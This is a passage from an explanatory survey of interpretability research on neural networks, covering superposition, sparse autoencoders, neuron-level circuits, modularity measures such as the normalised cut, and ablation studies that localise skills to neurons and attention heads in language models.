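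Some invented numbers show how the corrected design works. Suppose a layer of 10,000 neurons has to carry 3,000 unrelated circuits, each ten neurons wide, and at most two circuits run on any input. If each circuit had its own neurons, only 1,000 would fit. The design copies each circuit neuron onto several network neurons, say five, chosen so that any two circuit neurons share at most one. Then:

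network neurons used by each circuit: 10 × 5 = 50 of 10,000  
circuits that use each network neuron: 3,000 × 50 / 10,000 = 15  
other circuits that overlap with a given one: about 75

The next layer averages a circuit neuron's five copies, so another active circuit can change that average by at most a fifth of the other circuit's signal.

Every neuron in this layer is polysemantic, with 15 unrelated uses. Each weight is the sum of contributions from all the circuits that use both neurons it connects. An analyst who examined neurons and weights one at a time would find no function confined to any one of them. Yet the circuits run almost independently, and each uses only 0.5% of the layer. Removing one circuit's 50 neurons would destroy that circuit, remove a fifth of the signal from about 75 others, and leave more than 2,900 unaffected. The network is nearly modular in function, but its modules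 share neurons.

The main difficulty is noise. Running circuits leak into idle ones, and in the next layer the idle circuits pass the disturbance back as noise. The design suppresses most of this by keeping the neurons of idle circuits below ReLU's cut-off, where small disturbances have no effect. If z circuits run at once, a layer of D neurons can hold circuits of width d up to roughly this number, leaving out constants and logarithms:

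maximum number of circuits ≈ D² / (z² · d²)

The omitted constants can be large. *Rotations in Superposition* reports a test with hand-written weights, in which the design worked when the number of circuits times (d/D)² was below 0.004. The invented layer is just under that limit, at 0.003. Circuits have to share neurons once there are more than D/d of them, so by this rule a layer must be at least 250 times as wide as each circuit for sharing to work. In Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta language model with 14,336 neurons in each MLP block, overlapping circuits could then be up to about 57 neurons wide.

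### Does training produce such circuits?

These designs show what weights could do, but trained networks might work differently. *Circuits in Superposition 2* predicts that in any network of this kind, each circuit will use only a small fraction of the neurons, because a neuron that lets signal through also lets noise through. If this is true of trained models, it would help circuit analysis.

The evidence from small trained networks is mixed. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a network that learned to compute pairwise ANDs with dense connections, unlike the sparse ones in the theory. A researcher who worked on *Circuits in Superposition 2* also got dense connections when training networks with a single layer of computation. Adding noise to the inputs, to imitate the input to a later layer, made the connections sparse. That experiment is preliminary, but it suggests that single-layer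 networks are a poor test, since the worst noise appears only from the second layer on.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) give the clearest trained example in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. They trained a network with 50 neurons to apply ReLU to each of 100 inputs, which were each nonzero 2% of the time. An earlier network of this type had seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced the earlier network's advantage to a connection that bypassed the neurons and mixed the inputs, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed this connection.

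The network computed 50 of the 100 functions well and ignored the other 50 when it was trained on the usual squared error. When it was trained on the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well. Higher powers penalize large errors more. An error of 1 on half the functions and an error of 0.7 on all of them have almost the same mean square (0.50 and 0.49), but their mean fourth powers are 0.50 and 0.24.

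In the second network, each function used five to seven neurons and each neuron served ten to twelve functions. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one function's activations onto the neurons of another, the output switched to the other function in every pair they tested. The combination of neurons, rather than any single neuron, therefore identified the function.

Language models are trained on neither of these losses, so the experiment doesn't show which solution they learn. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites some indirect evidence from experiments on large language models, which seemed to correct small disturbances to their activations feature by feature, as the designs for computing in superposition require.

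### Features in place of neurons

If a layer stores more features than it has neurons, an analyst needs more units than neurons to separate them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network trained on the activations of the model under study. It expands the activations into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, and then reconstructs the activations from that list:

latents = ReLU(U · activations + b)  
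reconstruction = D · latents + c

Training penalises both reconstruction error and active latents, so the autoencoder learns to reconstruct each input from a few of its many latents. Each column of D is a candidate feature direction. An autoencoder with five latents could recover all five directions in the pentagon network from its two hidden units. Researchers have trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations.

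A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the latents are the model's own features. Shi and colleagues list several ways the two can differ. An autoencoder may split one feature among several latents, and a second training run may produce different latents. Some features are not single directions. For example, language models seem to arrange the days of the week in a circle, although the interpretation is disputed. Most worryingly, autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

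Another experiment tested autoencoders on a task in which GPT-2 completes a sentence with the right name. Earlier circuit analysis had already identified the properties that matter for this task. As a benchmark, researchers used labelled examples to build one direction for each property, and tested whether editing these directions controlled the model's answers. Autoencoders trained on text from the task came close to this benchmark. Those trained on general text did worse on every test, though the researchers had spent less effort tuning them.

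Sparse autoencoders describe activations at one place in the model but don't explain how the model computed them. Transcoders address this by learning to reproduce an MLP block's output from its input, again through a long list of latents that are mostly zero. Researchers can then replace the MLP blocks with transcoders and calculate how much each active latent contributes to later latents and to the answer. The result is an attribution graph, a map of the model's computation on one prompt.

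In 2025 Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic drew such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph contained groups of latents for Dallas, Texas and naming a capital, which together led to "Austin". The researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these explanations covered only a small part of the mechanism.

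Transcoders never reproduce a block's output exactly, so attribution graphs include error nodes that carry the difference between the block's actual output and the transcoder's. Researchers can measure how much an error node affects the answer, but they can't tell what it represents. If much of the effect passes through error nodes, the rest of the graph may be a poor guide to how the model reached its answer.

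### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they believed that individual neurons were hard to interpret and that features might be spread across many of them. Separately, researchers believed that circuits made of neurons could not be small. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this second belief and found that it depended largely on how people had measured neurons.

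Their main task was subject–verb agreement. Given "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and given "The parent", the reverse. Three harder versions add a second noun, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each version, Arora and colleagues ranked the units of Llama 3.1 8B by their estimated effect on 300 pairs of sentences and kept the highest-scoring ones as the circuit. They then fixed all the other units of that type at their average activations and measured the result on 40 new pairs:

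faithfulness = (circuit alone − all units ablated) / (full model − all units ablated)

Here each term is the model's preference for the correct verb. If the preference is 5 for the full model, 1 with all units ablated and 4.6 for the circuit alone, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. They also ran the opposite test, ablating the circuit and keeping everything else. If the circuit contains all the units that matter, the preference should drop as far as it does with all units ablated.

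Earlier comparisons had often used the output of an MLP block, after its last matrix has mixed the neurons together. The individual coordinates of that output, like those of the residual stream, have no special status. One of two changes Arora and colleagues made was to measure the neurons themselves, before the mixing, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

The other change was a better estimate of each neuron's effect. The standard method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between two activations, and Arora and colleagues used ten steps. Their alternative, RelP, freezes the nonlinearities at the values they take on the current prompt, which makes the rest of the calculation much closer to linear. It otherwise works like attribution patching and needs only one backward pass.

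With both changes, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, and the 200 counts a neuron twice if it is used at two different words. Equally faithful circuits made of autoencoder latents were no smaller. Neurons were also competitive with latents in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Neurons are also actual parts of the model, so using them adds no reconstruction error.

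This is strong evidence that a circuit made of neurons can be small, but weaker evidence on whether the circuit is simple. When Arora and colleagues also selected the connections between neurons, they needed about 100,000 of them to reach a faithfulness above 80%. That is too many for a person to look through, unlike a list of 200 neurons. The main task is also narrow, with sentences built from templates, and the tests don't show what else the same neurons do.

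Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas question on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Their method returned 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups like those in Anthropic's graph. Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

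These interventions show that the neurons affect the answer roughly as their labels suggest. The six-part diagram, however, covers less than a tenth of the neurons the method found. Arora and colleagues had also removed 12 neurons by hand because they appeared in every circuit and at many positions in the text. The model may well need those neurons, but they aren't specific to capitals.

### Rare firing and single meanings

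Many neurons outside a 200-neuron circuit can be active at the same time as the circuit. *Circuits in Superposition 2* puts the share of active MLP neurons in GPT-2 at about 20%. In the smallest GPT-2, which has 36,864 MLP neurons, that would be about 7,400 at each token. Most of these contribute little to any particular choice, such as whether to output "is" or "are".

Any such percentage depends on how small an activation must be to count as off. GPT-2 and newer models such as Llama 3.1 use smooth versions of ReLU, which output small values instead of exact zeros for most negative inputs, so strictly speaking almost every neuron is always active. Inactive neurons are easier to identify in mixture-of-experts models, which divide their MLP blocks into many smaller ones, called experts, and send each token through only a few. The neurons in the other experts do not run at all.

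A neuron can be rarely active without being selective. Suppose a neuron responds to ten unrelated features, each present at 0.1% of tokens. It is active at only about 1% of tokens, yet any of the ten features could explain a given activation. Superposition favours this situation, because features can share a neuron with little interference only if they are rare. Conversely, a neuron that only detects English text has a single meaning but would be active most of the time in an English document.

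High firing rates don't rule out superposition either. Two neurons can together compute max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1). The result is 0 when x is negative and 1 when x is above 1, so small disturbances in either range have no effect. Both neurons are active when x is above 1, so a network could suppress noise with neurons that are on much of the time.

Some neurons in the agreement circuits show how hard it is to count a neuron's meanings. In Llama 3.1, a neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. One neuron in layer 30 is strongly positive on the English word "it" and strongly negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns, including the word for "person". A count of active neurons would treat these cases the same, although the neuron pushes later layers in opposite directions.

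Descriptions can also make a neuron look stranger than it is. In a separate experiment on addition, Arora and colleagues found a neuron that contributed to the answer almost only when the sum ended in 7. An automatic labelling system had described it as responding to years in texts about US presidents and history, with examples ending in 7. The neuron might respond to two different things, or it might just detect numbers that end in 7.

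Mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their neurons on each input, could in principle reduce the need for features to share neurons. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that such a model could replace one polysemantic neuron with several dedicated ones without extra computation. They predicted that these models would have less superposition, but Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction.

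## How neurons are connected

Circuit analysis needs neurons that are selective and that each depend mainly on a few others. This second property should be visible in the weights. When Filan told Shah that he was trying to identify modules in networks, he had in mind a test of structural modularity, which treats the trained weights as a graph and checks whether the graph divides into groups.

### The normalised cut

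In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan, Casper and colleagues built graphs from image classifiers. Edges connect neurons in adjacent layers, and each edge's weight is the absolute value of the network's weight between the two neurons. The graphs ignore biases.

To score a division into groups, they used the normalised cut, or n-cut. For each group, it divides the weight of the edges leaving the group by the group's total edge weight, and then adds up the results:

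n-cut = sum over groups of (weight leaving the group / total edge weight of the group)

A group's total counts each internal edge twice, once for each end, and each edge leaving the group once. Suppose a network has two groups. The edge weights within each group add up to 9, and those between the groups add up to 2. Each group's total is 2 × 9 + 2 = 20, so the n-cut is 2/20 + 2/20 = 0.2. If every neuron were equally connected to every other, about half of each group's edge weight would leave it, and the n-cut would be about 1. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of edge weight that leaves a group, which is 10% in the example and about 50% in the equally connected network.

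No practical algorithm is guaranteed to find the best division of a large graph. Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering, which places strongly connected neurons close together in an abstract space and then groups neighbours. They set the number of groups to 12.

A low n-cut can come from depth alone. Take a network of 48 equally wide layers with identical weights, and let each group be four consecutive layers. A typical group contains three sets of connections, and one more set at each end links it to the rest of the network. Internal connections count twice because both ends are in the group, so only 2 / (2 × 3 + 2) = 25% of the group's edge weight leaves it, although nothing in the network is specialised. Filan and colleagues therefore randomly shuffled the weights within each layer, 50 times for most networks and 100 times for the largest, and clustered every shuffled copy. The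 copies have the same depth and the same weights as the trained network, so any difference in n-cut must come from how training arranged the weights.

### Trained networks and their shuffled copies

The table gives some of their results, with each n-cut divided by 12 to show the share of edge weight that leaves a group. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs. VGG and ResNet are families of image classifiers.

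| Network | n-cut, trained | n-cut, shuffled | Share leaving, trained | Share leaving, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 10.02 | 10.17 | 83.5% | 84.7% |
| MLP, MNIST, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 74.0% | 76.5% |
| MLP, MNIST, dropout and pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 | 69.6% | 77.1% |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 10.69 | 10.67 | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 8.19 | 3.82 | 68.2% | 31.8% |
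| VGG, CIFAR-10, dropout and pruned | 6.34 | 7.98 | 52.8% | 66.5% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 7.80 | 8.21 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4.13 | 4.19 | 34.4% | 34.9% |

The MLPs in the table were more clustered than chance: in each setting, all five networks that Filan and colleagues trained had a lower n-cut than all 50 of their shuffled copies. Pruning, here deleting 90% of the weights during further training, lowered the n-cut. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, lowered it further relative to the shuffled copies. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of this work, found almost no overlap between the n-cuts of networks trained with and without dropout. In *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, Lange et al. also found that dropout greatly increased modularity, while other ways of restraining the weights had modest effects.

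Those other methods had irregular effects in Filan and colleagues' experiments. L1 regularisation penalises the absolute size of the weights and pushes many of them towards zero. MLPs trained with it on MNIST had an n-cut of 9.06, against 6.50 for their shuffled copies, so they were much less clustered than the copies. L2 regularisation, which penalises squared weights, sometimes produced n-cuts near zero because a few small groups of neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest. Filan and colleagues retrained those networks until the problem went away.

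Convolutional networks, the usual design for images, were less consistently clustered than MLPs. The small ones were mostly no more clustered than their shuffled copies, and the VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 usually needed both dropout and pruning to be more clustered than expected by chance. But all six large ImageNet classifiers had lower n-cuts than at least 99 of their 100 shuffled copies. The differences were small, about 1% to 7% of the n-cut.

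The number of groups also mattered. Pruned MLPs gave much the same results with 4, 7 or 10 groups as with 12, but with two groups, none of 40 networks was significantly more clustered than chance. On MNIST without dropout, the two-group n-cut was 0.33 for both trained and shuffled networks. The two-way split with the lowest n-cut probably separates a network's early layers from its late ones, and shuffling within layers hardly changes the n-cut of that split.

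Clustering seems to come from learning and not just from many small weight updates. When Filan and colleagues trained MLPs on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels, the networks learned nothing and were no more clustered than their shuffled copies, even after 1,000 passes through the data. With only 3,000 images, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised every image and became more clustered than chance.

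They also tested whether clusters form because parts of the network do separate jobs. Each image in one dataset contained two digits side by side, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so it could process the digits separately before combining them. In a second dataset, both halves showed the same digit, which was also the answer. After pruning, the n-cut was 0.72 below that of the shuffled copies on the first task and 0.11 below on the second, as expected if separate jobs produce clusters. With pictures of clothing in place of digits, the two tasks gave similar results (0.41 and 0.35 below). Training on a mixture of digits and images of vertical lines gave an n-cut between those for the two datasets alone. If the network had formed separate regions for each kind of image, the n-cut should have been lower than both.

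### What the groups do

Hod, Filan and colleagues (*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, 2021) tested whether groups of neurons found by clustering do anything distinct. They clustered each network in four ways, using either its weights or the correlations between its neurons' activity, and either the whole network at once or one layer at a time. They then split each group by layer and compared every piece with 19 random sets of neurons of the same size from the same layer.

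They first measured importance, the accuracy a network loses when a group is removed. In every network they tested this way, more groups than expected were highly important compared with random sets. On average, removing a group found from the weights did roughly 50% more damage than removing a random set in VGG-16, but only about half as much damage as removing a random set in the VGG network trained on CIFAR-10. Clustering therefore picks out some unusually important groups along with many unimportant ones.

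A group can be important without having a single function, so Hod and colleagues also measured coherence. For each group, they generated an image that excited all its neurons as strongly as possible. If one image can strongly excite a whole group, the neurons in it probably detect related things. Groups found using the weights of VGG-16 and VGG-19 scored roughly 10% to 20% higher than random sets on this measure. Neurons that take strong inputs from the same places will often respond to the same images, so some of this similarity may result from how the groups were chosen.

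However, the groups did not specialise in particular classes of image. If a group recognised trucks, removing it should reduce accuracy on trucks much more than on anything else. In most of the networks Hod and colleagues tested, removing a group reduced accuracy more evenly across classes than removing random neurons did. The groups could still specialise in another way. For example, a group of neurons that detects edges would have a specific function but help the network recognise every class. Groups based on weights did about as well overall as groups based on activity, so the weights alone contain some information about what neurons do.

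Language models show a similar pattern. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) found that communities of modules in Llama 2 models each had a distinct mix of skills. But types of skill were not concentrated in particular communities as they are in regions of the human brain.

### Clustered and enmeshed

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, came to what looks like the opposite conclusion from Filan and colleagues: ordinary trained networks form "highly enmeshed" clusters. They divided a layer's input neurons and output neurons into k groups each, paired the groups up, and measured how much of the squared weight lies within the pairs:

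C = squared weights within paired groups / all squared weights

A score of 1 means the groups do not interact. With k equal groups and no structure, the score is 1/k. A network trained on CIFAR-10 scored about 0.6 with two groups, where chance is 0.5. Pythia-70m, a small language model, also scored 0.60 with two groups, but with four it scored 0.24, slightly below the chance level of 0.25.

These scores probably understate how modular the networks are. With four groups on each side, a layer's weights form 16 blocks. Shifting the pairing one step at a time gives four pairings that together use each block once, so their scores add up to 1 and at least one must reach 0.25. A score of 0.24 therefore means that a different pairing of the same groups would have scored higher. The two-group scores probably overstate modularity, because spectral clustering can return groups of unequal size. A layer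 with identical weights everywhere scores 0.60 if both sides are split 72% to 28%.

Even so, the two papers agree more than their wording suggests. In the unpruned MNIST network, 83.5% of the average group's edge weight leaves the group, compared with 84.7% after shuffling. That gap is about four times the standard deviation among the shuffled copies, so it is very unlikely to be luck, but it is only 1.2 percentage points. A group with five sixths of its edge weight leading outside it is hard to study in isolation. In ResNet-50 the gap is about 60 standard deviations but only half a percentage point. "More clustered than chance" means that training left some structure in the arrangement of the weights. Circuit analysis depends more on how much the groups still interact, which is what "highly enmeshed" describes.

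But a network may still have small circuits when these methods find no separate groups, because the methods put every neuron in exactly one group. In the designs for computing in superposition, thousands of nearly independent circuits share neurons, so no such division could separate them. Modules may also consist of directions instead of neurons. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* reports that removing directions separates syntax from semantics in language models, even though the two use overlapping sets of neurons.

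### Training the groups apart

Golechha and colleagues then trained networks to have separate groups, by rewarding a high C alongside accurate predictions:

training loss = prediction error − λ × C

λ sets the weight given to modularity. The groups were arbitrary, equal-sized blocks of neighbouring neurons. Starting from groups found by clustering gave a slightly higher C at first, but the advantage disappeared during training.

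The method separated the groups almost completely. After two passes through the fine-tuning data, Pythia-70m's score with four groups rose from 0.24 to 0.97. A one-layer transformer learned to add numbers modulo 113 with no interaction between groups in any of its parts. It seemed to use the same algorithm as an ordinary transformer trained on that task.

Modular training also made circuits smaller. For each class in CIFAR-10, Golechha and colleagues deleted the connections that did not contribute to recognising it and counted the parameters that remained. Circuits in the ordinary network had 61.25% more parameters on average, so those in the modular network were about 38% smaller. Some of this reduction comes directly from the training method. With four equal groups, three quarters of a layer's weights run between groups, and training pushes those weights towards zero, so a pruning algorithm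 can delete them without loss.

The groups did not become more specialised. Golechha and colleagues tested what a group could do alone by switching off all the others, and what the others could do without it by switching off only that group. The first version of their paper emphasised signs of specialisation in the CIFAR-10 network, such as a group that was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks. The revised version of July 2025, retitled *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, covered image classifiers and the language models GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma, and concluded that clustered models showed no more task specialisation than ordinary ones. A short precursor, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024), had described the circuits for different classes as disjoint. Golechha withdrew the precursor in July 2025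 as well.

The GPT-2 results help to explain this. In the ordinary model, about 30% of examples needed more than one group, compared with about 1% in the modular model. But for many examples in the modular model, three of the four groups were each enough on their own, so the groups had become interchangeable rather than specialised. Cutting the connections between groups stops them from working together, but it doesn't stop them from learning the same things.

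Filan and colleagues earlier found that initializing an MLP with weaker weights between groups of neurons lowered its final n-cut without reducing accuracy, though this was much less effective in convolutional networks. Other training methods directly reward groups for having separate functions, which may be necessary if separating their connections doesn't separate their functions.

### What weights leave out

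A large weight does not always carry a strong signal. If a neuron's bias is so negative that no input in the data activates it, its outgoing weights have no effect on that data, however large they are. A graph that ignores biases would still show them as strong connections. A graph can also understate the influence of small weights, because many of them can add up to a large effect. Taking the absolute values of weights also hides whether two inputs reinforce each other or cancel out.

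Another problem is that rescaling a neuron can change the n-cut without changing the network's function. Suppose a neuron has one incoming edge of weight 1 from its own group and one outgoing edge of weight 1 to another group, so half of its edge weight leaves the group. Rescaling the neuron by a factor of ten changes the weights to 10 and 0.1, and then only about 1% leaves. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* points out that the n-cut stays the same when all the weights grow by the same factor, but this doesn't hold when individual neurons are rescaled. When Filan and colleagues trained networks to be clustered, they first put every neuron's incoming weights on a common scale. Otherwise training could have improved the n-cut without changing what the network computed.

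### Wiring through the residual stream

Transformers do not fit this kind of graph well, because no weights directly connect their components, which pass information to each other only through the residual stream. The strength of the connection between two components depends on how closely the directions one writes to match those the other reads from.

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, calculated this alignment for every pair of writer and reader, about 630 million pairs in the smallest GPT-2. For two neurons, the score is the cosine of the angle between the direction one writes and the direction the other reads, ignoring the sign. It is 1 if the directions match and 0 if they are perpendicular. The stream in this model has 768 dimensions, so two random directions typically score about 1/√768 ≈ 0.036. Exact zeros are rare, so almost every component has at least a weak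 connection to every later one. Many weak connections together can outweigh a strong one. If 10,000 neurons each wrote with a strength of 1 in random directions, a later neuron would typically receive a total of about √(10,000/768) ≈ 3.6, more than a single perfectly aligned neuron of the same strength could send.

Training does give these connections some structure. In the seven models Wang mapped, 70% to 89% of pairs of heads were either much more or much less aligned than random directions would be. The heads within a model also formed communities. One community contained all five known induction heads, which let the model copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. When Wang removed that community, the model lost 94.7% of its ability to copy this way.

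This is better evidence of a link between wiring and function than the image classifiers provide. But the community is not dedicated to copying, since it also contains two of the three heads known to supply the right name in the name-completion task. Wang combined the alignment scores of all the heads to find a smaller target for deletion. Deleting two dimensions of the residual stream removed 82% to 96% of the copying ability in six models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Many heads can use the same two dimensions, so a graph of heads would not show the dimensions as a separate group.

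Wang's map covers the channels that the weights allow, whether or not the model uses them. In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) compared such a map with correlations in the heads' activity. In Llama 3.1 8B, the heads in each layer come in sets of four that share some of their weights, and activity was about twice as strongly correlated between heads in the same set as between heads in different sets (0.36 against 0.18). But heads in the same layer cannot pass information to each other. Their activity is correlated partly because they all read the same stream, and Li and colleagues had to correct for the stream's overall size before comparing the heads. Correlated activity, like aligned weights, therefore does not prove that one component is using another's output.

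## What fails when parts of a language model are switched off

Researchers have to intervene in a model to find out which of its parts a task needs. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) did this for 46 tasks in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters.

The test's four task categories come from neuroscience. In people, separate brain networks support language, formal reasoning, reasoning about physical objects and reasoning about other minds. The test included 8 language tasks, such as verb agreement; 20 formal tasks in arithmetic, logic and code; 9 physical tasks, such as judging whether something floats; and 9 social tasks, such as inferring what someone feels. Each task consists of pairs of prompts with one difference that changes the answer, such as "132 - 129 =" and "130 - 129 =".

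For each task, Han and colleagues scored every MLP neuron by attribution patching and kept the top 0.1%, which is 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. The average Jaccard index was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Since the sets are equal in size, two tasks share roughly 23% of their top neurons if they are in the same domain and 6% if they are not. Two random sets would share 0.1%. Even related tasks therefore have mostly different top neurons, but unrelated tasks still share far more than expected by chance. Grouping the tasks into four clusters by overlap alone came close to reproducing the four domains, with a score of 0.78 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance.

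The ablation experiment tested whether the neurons that matter for one task also matter for another. The researchers took the top neurons for a source task and ran the model on a different, target task. They then gave those neurons the activations they would have had on the other version of the target prompt. If the target is "132 - 129 =", the chosen neurons behave as if the prompt were "130 - 129 =". Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when both tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not. All six models showed the same pattern, but the domains differed a great deal:

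| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Own neurons swapped: loss on own tasks | Own neurons swapped: loss on other domains' tasks | Other domains' neurons swapped: loss on own tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

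The overall average of 25.9 points mostly reflects formal reasoning, which supplies 380 of the 580 source-target pairs within a domain. If each domain counted equally, the average would be about 19 points. Many of the formal tasks are also similar to each other. Eight are sums or products that differ only in the operation, the number of operands and whether they use digits or words. A mechanism for arithmetic alone could therefore produce much of the effect, without any broader module for formal reasoning.

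The evidence for a separate group of social neurons is weak. Performance on social tasks fell by 7.9 points when the neurons switched off came from other social tasks, and by 3.7 points when they came from elsewhere. Neither ablation comparison for this domain was statistically significant.

The separation also depends on looking only at the highest-scoring neurons. When Han and colleagues used the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. They repeated the ablations at this threshold in only one model, Qwen2.5-32B, where the losses were 43.0 and 16.6 points.

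### Shared vocabulary

Tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words. Physical problems mention objects and materials, and social problems mention people and feelings, so the neuron overlap might only reflect what the prompts are about. To check, Han and colleagues repeated the clustering using four measures of prompt similarity instead of neuron overlap. Sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of a whole sentence as a vector, came closest to the four domains, scoring 0.39. Word vectors scored 0.36, a comparison of word frequencies 0.12, and Qwen2.5-32B's own input embeddings 0.04. All are well below the 0.78 for neuron overlap.

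They also fitted a regression that predicted the overlap of each pair of tasks from the similarity of their prompts and whether the tasks belonged to the same domain. Domain still predicted overlap after controlling for each measure of similarity, but its standardised coefficient was only 0.14 when similarity was measured with sentence embeddings, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with the other three measures. Similar meaning therefore probably explains some of the overlap, but is unlikely to explain all of it, especially since GPT-2, which fails most of the reasoning tasks, did not show the same separation between kinds of reasoning.

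### Swapping and removing

Like other forms of activation patching, the swap hardly affects neurons that respond the same way to both prompts, such as those that help the model read "132 - 129 =" as a subtraction problem. Arithmetic could depend heavily on such neurons without the experiment detecting it.

Mean and zero ablation do remove this shared processing, and Han and colleagues tried both in Qwen2.5-32B. The losses across domains stayed at 1.3 points or less, which is good evidence that the top neurons for one domain do little for the others. But the losses within domains were also smaller than with a swap. With mean ablation, the loss on formal tasks fell from 32.9 points to 8.0, and the loss on physical tasks from 14.9 to 1.8. A swap is harsher because it supplies evidence for the wrong answer, whereas mean ablation only removes evidence for the right one. The large losses from swapping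 thus show that these neurons can push the model toward a wrong answer, but the model can do most of the tasks without them.

### Finding heads by removing many at once

The neurons in these experiments all belong to MLP blocks. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads instead. They set heads to zero in six Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion parameters and measured accuracy on standard tests.

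Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so removing each in turn takes 1,024 evaluations of the model. A greedy search, which removes the most damaging head and then tests all the others again, takes 5,120 evaluations to find five. Bair and colleagues needed only 100 to 400, because they removed a random set of heads each time and worked out afterwards which ones were responsible. They treated each result as a sum:

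accuracy = baseline + effects of all the heads removed + noise

Suppose a model has six heads and three runs give these changes in accuracy:

heads 1, 2 and 3 removed: −30  
heads 1, 4 and 5 removed: −30  
heads 2, 4 and 6 removed: 0

The simplest explanation is that removing head 1 costs 30 points and removing any other head costs nothing. Heads 3 and 5 could instead cost 30 points each. To choose between such explanations, the researchers used Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the effects:

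minimise: squared prediction error / (2 × number of runs) + λ × sum of |effect of each head|

The first explanation has a total effect of 30 and the second a total of 60, so Lasso selects the first. To find maths heads in Llama-3.1-8B, Bair and colleagues did 100 runs. In each run, they removed about 20 heads and tested the model on 100 questions from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. They then selected the five heads with the most negative estimated effects.

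The method assumes sparsity, meaning that only a few heads matter much for the task. If several hundred heads each contributed a little, 100 runs would be too few to tell them apart. It also assumes additivity, meaning that the loss from removing several heads is roughly the sum of their separate losses. This fails if two heads can stand in for each other, because removing only one has no effect. Each head is missing in only about two of the 100 runs, so the chance that two particular heads are ever missing together is about 4%, and the method would nearly always overlook such a pair. The greedy search found five heads whose removal lowered the GSM8K score by 55.4 points, while the faster method found five whose removal lowered it by 48.4, so the faster method seems to miss something, but not much.

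Averaged over three searches, removing the five heads lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K, normally 78.5%, by 40.6 points. Its average over four general benchmarks fell by 1.0 point. Removing five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by about 6 points. GSM8K requires a written solution and the general benchmarks are all multiple-choice, but the five heads probably do more than help with longer answers, because removing them also lowered the score on a separate multiple-choice arithmetic test by 60.2 points.

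Removing two heads caused most of the damage, lowering the score by about 35 points. Earlier research had found that one of them attends to the first number in an arithmetic expression and the other to the second. The remaining heads on the list matter less and are harder to identify. After 100 runs, only a third of the five selected heads matched the top five from testing heads one at a time.

Results for other models and skills varied more. The loss on maths ranged from 22.8 to 60.5 points across the six models, and the loss on a coding test from 6.9 to 49.0. Bair and colleagues tested swearing with twelve prompts. In the largest Qwen model, the loss on swearing averaged 33 points with a standard deviation of 30, so some searches probably found very little.

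These heads do not form a circuit for maths. When Bair and colleagues kept the task-specific heads and removed most of the others, the model performed poorly. They therefore call the heads "necessary, but not sufficient".

### Heads that many tasks need

The search also turned up heads whose removal damages many tasks at once, which Bair and colleagues call universal heads. They found them in all three Llama models and two of the three Qwen models, always in the first two layers. Removing one at a time from Llama-3.1-8B changed the average scores by this many points:

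| Head removed | Maths | Code | Swearing and rhyming | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, head 31 | −5.8 | −47.0 | −6.7 | −13.2 |
| Layer 1, head 29 | −81.3 | −63.4 | +0.3 | −37.9 |
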